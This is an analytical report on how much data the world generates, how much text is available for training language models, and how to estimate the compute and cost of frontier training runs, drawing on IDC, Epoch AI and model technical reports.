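IDC forecasts that the world will generate 17.1 petabytes of data a second in 2029, or about 540 zettabytes a year. That is growth of 25% a year, slightly slower than in the early 2020s, although Larini expects a billion AI agents to speed it up. In its 2024 edition, IDC predicted that data generation would surge only some time after the spread of AI.

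### Checks against storage and traffic

Storage capacity is easier to measure than data creation because manufacturers know how much they sell. Reinsel and colleagues report that the industry shipped 6.9 zettabytes of capacity in the 20 years before their 2018 study, counting disks, flash memory, tape and optical discs. The 33 zettabytes created in 2018 would have filled all of it almost five times. Enterprise Storage Forum's article must therefore be wrong that the world's devices and data centres held 16 zettabytes in 2016, because it treats the amount of data created in a year as the total amount stored.

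Reinsel and colleagues expected the industry to ship another 22 zettabytes of storage capacity from 2018 to 2025. They forecast that about 700 zettabytes of data would be created over those eight years, so the new devices could hold about 3% of it. Datanami puts shipments at 42 zettabytes, which would hold 6%. The share of data stored at some point is larger, because devices overwrite old data. For example, a surveillance system that keeps its footage for a month uses the same disk space 12 times a year.

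The gap between data created and storage capacity has widened since the series began. IDC calculated that the world had 185 exabytes of free storage in 2006, enough for everything created that year. For 2025, the 2018 white paper forecast 13.6 zettabytes of installed capacity in companies and cloud data centres, which it put at more than 80% of the world total. That total would therefore be less than 17 zettabytes, under a tenth of the data created that year, and older files would already occupy much of it.

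Official figures from China show an even larger gap. The national data survey found that China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025 and had 2.53 zettabytes in storage at the end of the year (刘, 2026, *2025年我国数据生产总量约占全球27%*). After deletions, the amount in storage grew 21% during the year, or by about 0.44 zettabytes, which is less than 1% of the data produced. Training and running AI models used about 0.2 zettabytes.

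The Chinese survey also gives a rough check on the world total. *2025年我国年度数据生产量达52.26ZB* (张, 2026) reports that China produced 27.44% of the world's data, which implies a world total of about 190 zettabytes, 13% below IDC's figure. The article gives no source for the world total, so the two estimates may not be independent. China's output grew 27% in 2025, close to IDC's rate for the world.

Internet traffic is a weaker check, because much of what IDC counts never crosses the internet. In 2007 the main networks carried about 68 exabytes, a quarter of the 281 exabytes IDC estimated. Television broadcasts, phone calls and copies made within a building could account for the difference, so the comparison neither confirms IDC's total nor rules it out.

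IDC's total of 218 zettabytes is about 27 terabytes a year for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 6.7 million bits a second. That is equivalent to more than one and a half standard-definition television streams per person, running constantly. People cannot watch that much, so if IDC's total is roughly right, a large part of it has to be video at much higher quality or data that machines create and copy and that nobody views.

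### How much to rely on the series

The main argument for using IDC's series is that it covers the whole world for nearly 20 years with one basic method, while none of the academic inventories described earlier goes past 2008. IDC also tracks sales of computers, phones, cameras and storage as part of its regular business, so it probably has better device counts than an academic group could afford. As with peak chip speeds, an error that is about the same percentage every year distorts the estimated amount of data more than its growth rate.

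That defence works only while the errors and the definitions stay the same. IDC has expanded its list of device classes from 49 to more than 70, and by 2012 its definition included data "consumed" as well as created and copied. Adding "consumed" may have made less difference than it appears to, because the 2007 model already included the broadcasts that people watched. IDC's taxonomy for 2025 and its forecast from the same year both have sections on what changed, but only buyers can read them.

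Comparing IDC's forecasts with its later estimates cannot show how accurate its model is, because both come from that model. If IDC overestimates how often people copy videos, the error will affect both. The storage figures are better supported, but they show only the maximum amount of data that could have been kept.

The sponsors of the free reports have an interest in large numbers, since EMC sold storage systems and Seagate sells hard drives. When Seagate announced the 175-zettabyte forecast, it calculated that storing that much data would take 12.5 billion of the largest drives then available, though it added that the industry shipped only a fraction of that. *AI drives enterprise storage demand as data piles up* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the drive maker WD published an IDC survey of 763 technology and business managers in September 2026, and that nearly all their organisations were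 storing more data because of AI.

There is little sign that sponsors pushed IDC's estimates upwards. IDC's forecasts were consistently lower than its later figures, and it sells the full forecasts to clients who want to plan with them. Its companion study of storage, *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025), describes the expansion of capacity as marked by "uncertainty and restraint", which would do little to promote disk sales. Sponsorship more plausibly affects which numbers are publicized. EMC's *New Digital Universe Study Reveals Big Data Gap* (2012) listed the 40-zettabyte forecast among its highlights and noted that it was 5 zettabytes higher than the previous forecast.

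Growth rates are safest to calculate from a single edition of the forecast, because IDC can apply the same definitions to the first and last years. Rates calculated this way are 27% a year for 2018 to 2025 and 25% for 2025 to 2029. The rate of 46% a year between the 2006 and 2025 totals combines real growth with the switch from analogue to digital, new device categories and revised assumptions about copying, and IDC has not published enough to separate them.

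## How much of the data generated can train a model

The text that trains a large language model takes up little space. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. That much text would fit on five of the largest hard drives sold in 2018, and is roughly one three-billionth of the 175 zettabytes of data that IDC forecast for 2025.

### From all data to usable text

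Most of the world's data is excluded because it is video, sensor readings or other non-text material. An hour of standard-definition television takes up about 1.8 gigabytes. Someone talking for an hour would say about 9,000 words, which take up 53 kilobytes as text, about 1/34,000 as much as the video.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to estimate how much text exists. In that version, which they heavily revised in 2024, they assumed that each person says or writes 5,000–20,000 words a day and that between 0.5% and 50% of these pass through a digital device, including during phone calls. Over the years, that adds up to about 146,000 trillion words. Stored as text, they would take up less than one exabyte, a tiny fraction of the data IDC counts in a single year.

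| Data | Size (petabytes) |
|---|---|
| All data created in 2025 (IDC) | 218,000,000 |
| Original data created in 2025 (IDC) | 22,000,000 |
| All words that ever passed through a digital device | 870 |
| Text on the web, closed platforms and messaging apps | 12 |
| Text on the indexed web | 2 |
| Microsoft's unique training text, 2026 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3's training text | 0.06 |

The table understates the contrast because the first two rows are flows for a single year, while the others are stocks that built up over many years.

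Much of the text that people write is private. In the revised study, closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold about a quadrillion tokens, twice as much as the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use much of it, because training on private messages would violate users' privacy, social media posts are of lower quality than web pages, and competing companies control the platforms. Some companies do use part of what they hold, including Microsoft, which trains on some consumer data from Copilot, Bing and MSN unless users opt out.

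The indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Many of these are copies or junk. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its model of that name, explains how the company removes them. The company collects text from its own web crawl, Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), PDFs, books, journals and public code. It strips menus and footers from web pages, then deletes exact copies and near-copies. It also deletes pages generated from a template, such as calculator pages that differ only in their numbers. Further filters remove spam, AI-written text and copies of the tests that developers use to compare models.

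After these steps, 29.2 trillion unique tokens remained from all sources. According to Epoch AI, Common Crawl alone contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering.

Legal limits further reduce the data available for training. Microsoft's crawler skips pages whose owners have opted out through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, and the company excludes sites on a US government list of piracy markets. The Decoder objects that this makes site owners responsible for opting out, and notes that courts are still deciding whether training on unlicensed text is fair use. A ruling against fair use could reduce the amount of usable text even if all of it remained online.

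### Forecasting when the text runs out

The 2022 study compared the growth of training sets with the stock of text available. It estimated the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. To get this figure, the researchers first estimated the amount of text in books, scientific papers and code. For papers, they multiplied 170 million by 6,000 words each to get about 1 trillion words. They then assumed that these three sources make up 30–50% of a good training set, with filtered web pages and similar material providing most of the rest.

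They expected the stock of high-quality text to grow 4–5% a year, while training sets were growing 69% a year, which doubles them every 15.8 months. At those rates, training sets would reach the size of the stock in mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. Text of any quality would last until 2032 if training sets kept growing at their past rate, or until about 2040 if the supply of computing limited their growth.

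The forecast for high-quality text was wrong. Llama 3's training set already contained about 12 trillion words in April 2024. A year later, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words, well above the top of the range.

The 2024 revision moved the median date of full use to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI attributes the change to two findings by other researchers. The first, that carefully filtered web pages can work better than collections of books and papers, raised the estimated stock fivefold. The second, that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five. The new estimate was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because this figure counts repeated use, it corresponds to only about 60–150 trillion different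 tokens.

These changes multiply to a factor of 10 to 25. The revised study has training sets growing 2.4× a year, so the extra text would last

ln 10 / ln 2.4 ≈ 2.6 years to ln 25 / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.7 years,

which explains most of the move from 2024 to 2028. For the same reason, a tenfold error in the stock would shift the date by only 2.6 years. Adding all the text on closed platforms and messaging apps would gain about a year and a half.

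Even after developers had used all the available text, they could keep improving models for a time by making them larger and training them on the same text. Epoch AI estimates that this could bring gains equivalent to a further hundredfold increase in training compute before the gains levelled off.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

The largest published training set grew by a factor of 2.4 in the year from Llama 3 to Qwen3, exactly the forecast rate. Another year at that rate would have brought it to about 86 trillion tokens by April 2026, but the published figures for 2026 are much lower. Microsoft used 30 trillion tokens in the main phase of training, and the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used 33 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, which would be more than 15 trillion if the text were split into tokens by other developers' methods.

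This is good evidence of a pause among developers that publish their figures, but little evidence about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which generally do not. The one much larger number in Epoch AI's table is 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 23 trillion for the smaller model in the same family. The larger figure appears to be calculated from estimated training compute, so it may include repeated text and other kinds of training.

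Estimates of long-run growth in training datasets also vary. Epoch AI now estimates that language datasets grow 3.7× a year, but its table includes many small research models. Its figures for GPT-3 in 2020 and Qwen3 in 2025 work out to growth of about 2.5× a year.

Microsoft's breakdown shows how a developer can run short of good text while leaving other text unused:

| Source | Unique tokens (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Average uses |
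|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| Web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Microsoft AI had almost enough unique text for the whole run, but it trained the model on at most about 17 trillion different tokens. It preferred to repeat mathematics five times rather than use all its web text once. A forecast based on the total stock of text does not account for this kind of shortage.

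The company allows at most eight passes through any dataset, and one of its experiments suggests that near-copies also cause problems. It trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each. One mix favoured science and mathematics, and about half of the other was code. The science-heavy model did better at first on a test of unseen science text, as its smaller counterparts had in trials, but the code-heavy model overtook it about halfway through training. The researchers suspect the cause was two high-quality but repetitive science sources, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the other.

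Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate, could in principle remove the limit. In 2024 Epoch AI considered it reliable only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Developers still use it selectively. DeepSeek filters mass-produced, automatically generated text out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse by learning from other models' output. Microsoft used no synthetic text in pre-training, the first and largest stage, but used it later, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary*. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large system for generating examples of AI agents at work. Moonshot, the model's developer, used this system after pre-training the model on 15.5 trillion tokens.

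Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Microsoft's later training used more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and 160,000 coding questions. Even at 1,000 tokens each, they would total less than 0.02% of the pre-training text. Developers can train the model on these questions for thousands of rounds, so they can spend much more on computing without finding more text.

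Images and video add less than their size in bytes suggests. Epoch AI counts an image or a second of video as roughly 30 text tokens. At 500 hours a minute, a year of YouTube uploads comes to about 28 trillion tokens, close to the size of one large training set. In standard definition, that video takes up about 4,000 times as many bytes as 28 trillion tokens of text. Developers are using more of this material, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that training on text and images together from an early stage improves a model's skill with both.

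### How more data raises the cost of training

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the compute needed for extra text depends on whether the model grows with it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) used more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to study how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. It found that the two should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. The paper tested this finding with Chinchilla, which used the same training compute as the earlier Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

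The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter. The number of parameters is then tokens / 20, which gives

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Doubling the text therefore doubles the size of the model and quadruples the compute. If the model stays the same size, the compute only doubles.

*DeepSeek-V4* falls between these cases. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, its larger model used 2.2 times as many tokens and had 1.3 times as many active parameters (49 billion instead of 37 billion), so it needed about 2.9 times the compute. If its active parameters had also grown 2.2 times, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters the same, it would have needed about 4.8 times the compute.

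Most developers now use far more text per parameter than the rule suggests:

| Model | Year | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 70 | 15 | 210 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 480 |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 22 | 36 | 1,600 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 35 | 30 | 860 |
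| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 | 33 | 670 |

A developer that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model for longer, because a smaller model costs less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best result only for a fixed training budget. Running a model takes a third as much computing per token as training it, so the computing used to run it matches the computing used to train it once users have put through three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3, that point comes at 45 trillion tokens.

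The table exaggerates the change for the last four models because they are mixtures of experts and the table counts only their active parameters. Microsoft AI estimates that the best ratio for its own design is roughly 100–200 tokens per active parameter, but its main runs use 500–1,000, about five times as many.

This practice also affects when the text could run out. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP by the formula above, though Epoch AI puts it at 5 × 10^28. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 200 tokens per parameter, a run on the same text would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, only about five times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that all the text would be used by 2027 if developers trained at five times the standard ratio, and by 2025 at 100 times, but published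 training sets have not grown that fast.

### What training data costs

Developers have taken most of their training text from the web without paying for it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) lists exceptions, including licensing deals with Reuters, The Atlantic, Wiley and Reddit. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were competing for high-quality sources and sometimes paid for them. Prices are hard to compare because the terms are often secret. Microsoft, for example, buys some of its data but does not publish a full list of suppliers.

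Developers can also avoid licence fees by using text in the public domain or under open licences. Existing collections of such text contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words, compared with about 12 trillion in Llama 3's training set.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Because the payment settled a legal dispute, it is a poor guide to what licensing the same books would have cost.

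Paid experts can supply material the web lacks, such as worked solutions to hard problems. Microsoft AI commissioned graduate-level solutions from outside companies, though it used them to test its models rather than train them. Published rates for preparing AI data range from about $1 to $50 an hour. At $50 an hour, a million solutions that each took an hour would cost $50 million. A large developer might be able to afford that, but it could not afford to pay people to write a whole pre-training set.

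Kandpal and Raffel estimated what that would cost for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

$3.85 / (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021 per word, or $2.1 billion per trillion words

At that rate, Llama 3's training text would cost about $26 billion. For most of the models, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training did. The factor would be 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, whose training was unusually cheap. Of ten companies that had recently trained large models, three would have owed the writers of their training text more than a year's revenue.

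The assumed pay is deliberately low. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write by this method, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, excluding printing. The estimate measures the labour behind the text, not its market price. Most people wrote their web pages for reasons other than training AI, and any number of developers can train on the same page, so developers could share the cost.

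Leading developers still spend far more on computing than on data. Epoch AI expects the reverse if data becomes the main constraint. Cheaper chips would then do less to lower the cost of a new model.

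## Estimating the cost of a frontier training run

Computing is usually the largest expense in training a frontier model, but developers rarely publish what they spend on it, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method multiplies the GPU-hours used by the market rental price. The other adds the cost of electricity to the value the developer's own hardware lost during the run. The two methods give similar growth rates for costs, but the rental estimate for a given model is about twice as high on average. Both methods cover only the final training run.

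### The rental method

A GPU's real speed is its peak performance multiplied by utilisation, and multiplying that by 3,600 gives the FLOP it performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by this number gives the GPU-hours, which leaves only the price:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, on H100s in FP16 at 35% utilisation:

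10^26 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 80 million GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs $160 million. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 33,000 GPUs.

Rents were higher by late 2026. At the mid-October prices from EconoTimes, the run would cost $220 million at the rate for completed rentals ($2.74 an hour) or $283 million at the median advertised rate ($3.53). But a customer for 33,000 GPUs would negotiate a contract, and the cost can depend more on when the contract is signed than on when the run takes place. A developer that signed a one-year contract in October 2025, at about $1.70 an hour, could have done the same run the following summer for $136 million.

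Utilisation is at least as uncertain as the rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, apply the formula to models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, with utilisation of 15–35% and rents of $1.50–3.00. For 10^26 FLOP, these ranges give a cost of $120 million to $560 million. Their utilisation range is lower than the usual 30–50% because they assume the companies used H800s, which have the same peak performance as H100s but slower memory and slower links between chips.

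Reinforcement learning lowers utilisation further, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks. Denain and Wu estimate utilisation during this stage at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 10% utilisation, each operation costs three and a half times as much as at 35%. Pricing a recent model accurately therefore requires knowing both the total FLOP and how the developer divided it between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

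### The amortised method

A developer that buys its chips still has them when the run ends, so counting their full price as part of one model's cost would overstate that cost. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) therefore limits the hardware cost to the value that the hardware loses during training.

They start with the price of a chip and add its share of the cost of the server and the network. Nvidia's eight-GPU servers cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as eight separate chips in the three generations for which they had both prices, so they use an average of 1.64 for other chips. The network that connects the servers makes up about 19% of the cost of a cluster, which multiplies the cost by another 1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.23. Together, these factors bring the cost per chip to about twice the chip's price. The server factor may be too high for the H100, since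 one cost breakdown they cite implies about 1.4.

The next step allows for the chip's age. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value as fast as new hardware improves, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a rate that Epoch AI had estimated for machine-learning GPUs in FP32:

value at start of training = purchase cost / 10^(0.14 × age in years)

After one year, new hardware offers 10^0.14 ≈ 1.38 times as much computing per dollar, so a buyer should pay only 1 / 1.38 ≈ 72% of the original price for the old chip. This falls to 52% after two years and 38% after three. The chip's age is measured from when it becomes available, which for GPUs means 90 days after they go on the market.

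The cost of the run is the value lost while it lasts:

amortised cost ≈ value at start × GPU-hours / 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 ≈ 0.32 is the share of its value the hardware would lose in a year if its value kept falling at the initial rate. The exact loss over a year is 28%, because the value falls more slowly as it shrinks. The difference hardly matters for most runs because they are much shorter than a year. The median length was 33 days among the models whose training time Cottier and colleagues knew. The approximation is useful because outsiders can often estimate GPU-hours without knowing how many chips the developer used or for how long.

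Energy comes last:

energy cost = GPU-hours × maximum power in kW × average share of maximum × overhead × price per kWh

GPUs draw 75% of their maximum power on average. Cooling and power distribution multiply energy use by 1.1 in the data centres of the largest technology companies and by 1.25 elsewhere.

The table shows the method's results for the same run of 10^26 FLOP, starting one year after the H100 became available. The calculation uses a power draw of 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, and an electricity price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

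| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Price of an H100 | $30,000 |
| With server and network (× 1.64 × 1.23) | $60,500 |
| Value after one year (× 0.724) | $43,800 |
| Value lost per hour (× 0.322 / 8,760) | $1.61 |
| Electricity per hour (1.3 × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.083) | $0.09 |
| Total per GPU-hour | $1.70 |
| Cost of 80 million GPU-hours | $137 million |

Buying the 33,000 chips with their servers and network would cost about $2 billion, or 15 times as much as the run. The purchase price is the better measure of how much money a company needs before it can start, while the amortised cost is more useful for judging whether a model earns back its cost.

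### Results for 41 frontier models

Cottier and colleagues began with a database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had an estimate of training compute and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Of these, 41 were among the ten most compute-intensive models when they were released. To price them, the researchers collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for 24 kinds of chip.

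| Measure of cost | Models | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| Amortised, without models trained on TPUs | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |
| Purchase of the hardware | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× |

Growth of 2.4× a year means costs doubled about every nine months. The amortised and rental methods give almost the same rate, which Cottier and colleagues take as a sign that the rate is robust. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods multiply a price by the same GPU-hours, so an error in the GPU-hours would distort both trends in the same way.

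The price assigned to Google's TPUs affects the estimated growth rate more than the choice of method does. Google did not sell the TPUs in the study, so Cottier and colleagues priced each one at the geometric mean of its estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a GPU with equal performance. For the TPU v4, these were about $2,200 and $12,100, which gives a price of about $5,200. When models trained on TPUs are excluded, costs grew 3.0× a year instead of 2.4×. Over seven years, that is a rise of about 2,200-fold instead of 460-fold.

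The most expensive model was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $40 million. Google's Gemini Ultra came second at $30 million. The hardware for GPT-4 would have cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortised figure. A ratio of that size is what the formula gives for a three-month run on chips that had been available for 21 months:

0.57 (value remaining) × 0.32 (yearly loss) × 0.25 (years) ≈ 4.6% of the purchase cost

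Estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. For a model trained on GPUs, the 90% range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The largest sources of error are the price of the chips and the number of GPU-hours.

On average, chips account for 44% of the amortised cost, the rest of the server for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. A 10% fall in chip prices alone would therefore lower the cost of a run by about 4.4%. Cottier and colleagues also put energy at 2–6% of a larger total that includes staff and experiments.

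### Why rental prices give about twice the cost

The rental price also has to cover the building, staff, loan interest, idle hours and the provider's profit margin, all of which the amortised method leaves out. In Epoch AI's model of a data centre with GB200 chips, the building and the running costs other than electricity make up about a quarter of the hourly cost. A developer that owns its data centre avoids the provider's margin but still pays for the building, so its full cost is somewhat higher than the amortised figure.

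Listed rental prices are also higher than what large customers pay. When Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes, some were substantially below the listed prices. Cottier and colleagues therefore used the listed price for a three-year commitment, even for shorter runs, because it seemed closest to what a developer would be offered. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, add that many frontier developers own the hardware they train on, so a rental price is the wrong measure for them.

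The gap between the rental and amortised costs depends on which rental price the estimator uses. In the first quarter of 2024, about a year after the H100 became available, SemiAnalysis put one-year H100 contracts at $2.50 to $3.10 an hour and its composite index at $5.78. The 10^26 FLOP run would have cost $225 million at the middle of the contract range and $464 million at the composite price, which are 1.6 and 3.4 times the amortised cost of $137 million.

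By late 2026, a large cloud company that owned GB200s could do the run for about $65 million at the same utilisation, including the building and an ordinary return on capital. Each GB200 cost it $2.02 an hour and was 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Renting H100s would cost more than three times as much, even at the lower transaction price of $2.74 an hour, partly because the GB200 is a better chip and partly because the shortage had raised margins.

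Very few developers have published both their computing use and their costs, so Cottier and colleagues could test their methods on only two models. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used 1.16 million GPU-hours on A100s. The whole project cost about €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. The amortised estimate for it is $0.8–0.9 million and the rental estimate is $2 million. Meta's OPT-175B ran for 793.5 hours on a cluster that cost about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total. The rental estimate for that run, $1.5 million, is closer than the amortised estimate of $0.7 million, which is 65% too low.

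The BLOOM case therefore supports the amortised method, while the OPT case supports the rental method. Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised method for frontier models when the data allow it, and consider rental prices good enough for measuring growth. If a developer is known to rent its chips, the rental formula with a negotiated price gives a more direct estimate.

### Did old chips lose value as fast as assumed?

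The amortised method assumes that hardware loses 28% of its value every year. H100 rental prices allow a rough test of this assumption, because a chip is worth what it can still earn. Part of the rent covers the building and running costs, which do not fall as the chip ages. The table deducts $0.60 an hour for these costs from the middle of SemiAnalysis' price range for one-year contracts and compares the rest with a decline of 28% (0.14 orders of magnitude) a year.

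| Date | One-year contract | Left for the hardware | Predicted from early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | $2.45 | – |
| 2024 Q4 | $2.00 | $1.40 | $1.45 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.10 | $1.08 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | $1.80 | $0.92 |

The assumption fits well up to October 2025, but partly by luck. Without the $0.60 deduction, rents fell by only 0.10 orders of magnitude a year. Some of the fall after 2023 also came from the end of that year's GPU shortage rather than from better chips. By April 2026, the hardware was earning almost twice what the assumption predicts.

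Rents stayed high for most of the year. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported in November that H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year and one analysis linked the rise to tighter credit. According to 정, the trading platform Ornn commented that an ordinary depreciation model would show the H100 losing value while the market was paying more for it. Reports of unsold servers in late November suggest that the shortage may have been easing, so part of the gap could close again.

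The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts that run into 2029 for A100s, a chip released in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. If a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, it would be worth 5% of its original price after nine years. The contracts show that the chips will still be useful at that age, but it is hard to say how much they will be worth without knowing the rent.

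Wear does not seem to limit how long GPUs stay in use. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from a university supercomputer where operators replaced only six of 1,056 GPUs, or 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. A more widely quoted figure of 9% a year, from Meta's training of Llama 3, counts interruptions, most of which a restart fixes. Cloud companies have retired older GPUs after seven to nine years, while the chips still worked. This evidence supports Cottier and colleagues' decision to ignore hardware failures and treat progress in new chips as the main reason GPUs lose value.

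Changing the depreciation rate has a limited effect on the estimates. Faster depreciation makes the chips worth less at the start of training but uses up a larger share of that value during the run, and the two effects partly cancel. Cottier and colleagues found that a rate of 0.10 lowers costs by 15% on average and a rate of 0.18 raises them by 10%. A rate of 0.30 raises them by 30%, and the growth rate of costs does not change significantly. The models in their study all predate the 2026 shortage.

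For a run in late 2026, though, no rate gives a sensible answer. At a rate of 0.14, the method puts the cost of the 10^26 FLOP run on H100s at about $60 million, because it assumes the chips have little value left. If the chips are losing no value, it puts the hardware cost at zero. But an owner who uses the chips for training gives up $220 million in income from renting them out at $2.74 per chip-hour. During a shortage, that lost income is a better measure of what the computing costs, even if the developer bought the chips years ago.

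### Bigger budgets and cheaper computing

A developer's training compute equals the amount it spends multiplied by the FLOP that each dollar buys. The yearly growth rates therefore multiply as well:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar

According to Epoch AI, training compute grows 5× a year and training costs grow 3.5× a year, which implies that computing per dollar grows about 1.4× a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, larger budgets account for 78% of the growth in compute and cheaper computing for 22%.

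Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At these rates, higher spending accounts for a factor of about 1,300 and cheaper computing for a factor of about eight.

The 1.4× is close to the 1.49× a year for AI chips sold since 2023, but the compute trend starts in 2020 and Epoch AI gives no starting date for the cost trend. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives an older, lower figure for cost growth, equivalent to 2.8× a year, which would leave 1.8× for computing per dollar. The compute trend is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year. If cost growth is held at 3.5× a year, that interval gives a range of 1.1× to 1.7× for computing per dollar.

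Cottier and colleagues estimate that spending grew 2.4× a year from 2016 to 2023. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that training compute grew around 4× a year, although for a somewhat different set of models and years. The table shows how the answer changes with the cost estimate.

| Period and cost estimate | Compute | Spending | Left for computing per dollar | Spending's share of the growth |
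|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2020, 2026 cost estimate | 5× | 3.5× | 1.4× | 78% |
| Since 2020, 2024 cost estimate | 5× | 2.8× | 1.8× | 65% |
| 2016–2023, all models | 4× | 2.4× | 1.7× | 63% |
| 2016–2023, without TPU costs | 4× | 3.0× | 1.3× | 79% |

Computing per dollar grew 1.7× a year for all models from 2016 to 2023, well above the 1.38× a year that machine-learning GPUs gained in FP32. Over seven years, these rates compound to about 36× and 9.5×, so the remaining factor of nearly four must come from something else.

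Lower precision could account for all of the gain beyond the FP32 trend. Developers moved from FP32 on ordinary units to 16-bit formats on tensor cores during these years, and Epoch AI credits lower precision with an eightfold improvement over ten years, or about 4.3-fold over seven at a steady pace. That figure comes from an analysis of power use rather than cost, so it is only a rough guide. Raising utilisation from a third to a half, the correction Cotra made to her own forecast, would add a factor of 1.5. Together with the FP32 trend, these factors multiply to more than the 36-fold gain, which is unsurprising because each comes from a different set of models. The low price assigned to TPUs also inflates the gain. Without TPU costs, the remaining growth is 1.3× a year, slightly below the FP32 trend.

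This calculation does not need a term for training time, although longer runs have helped developers reach higher totals. Training for twice as long on half as many chips takes the same number of GPU-hours and costs about the same, but the developer has to buy only half as many chips. Training times grew about 1.2× a year, so the purchase cost of the hardware should have grown about 2× a year, more slowly than the amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues measured 2.5×, and attribute the difference to the two trends covering different models.

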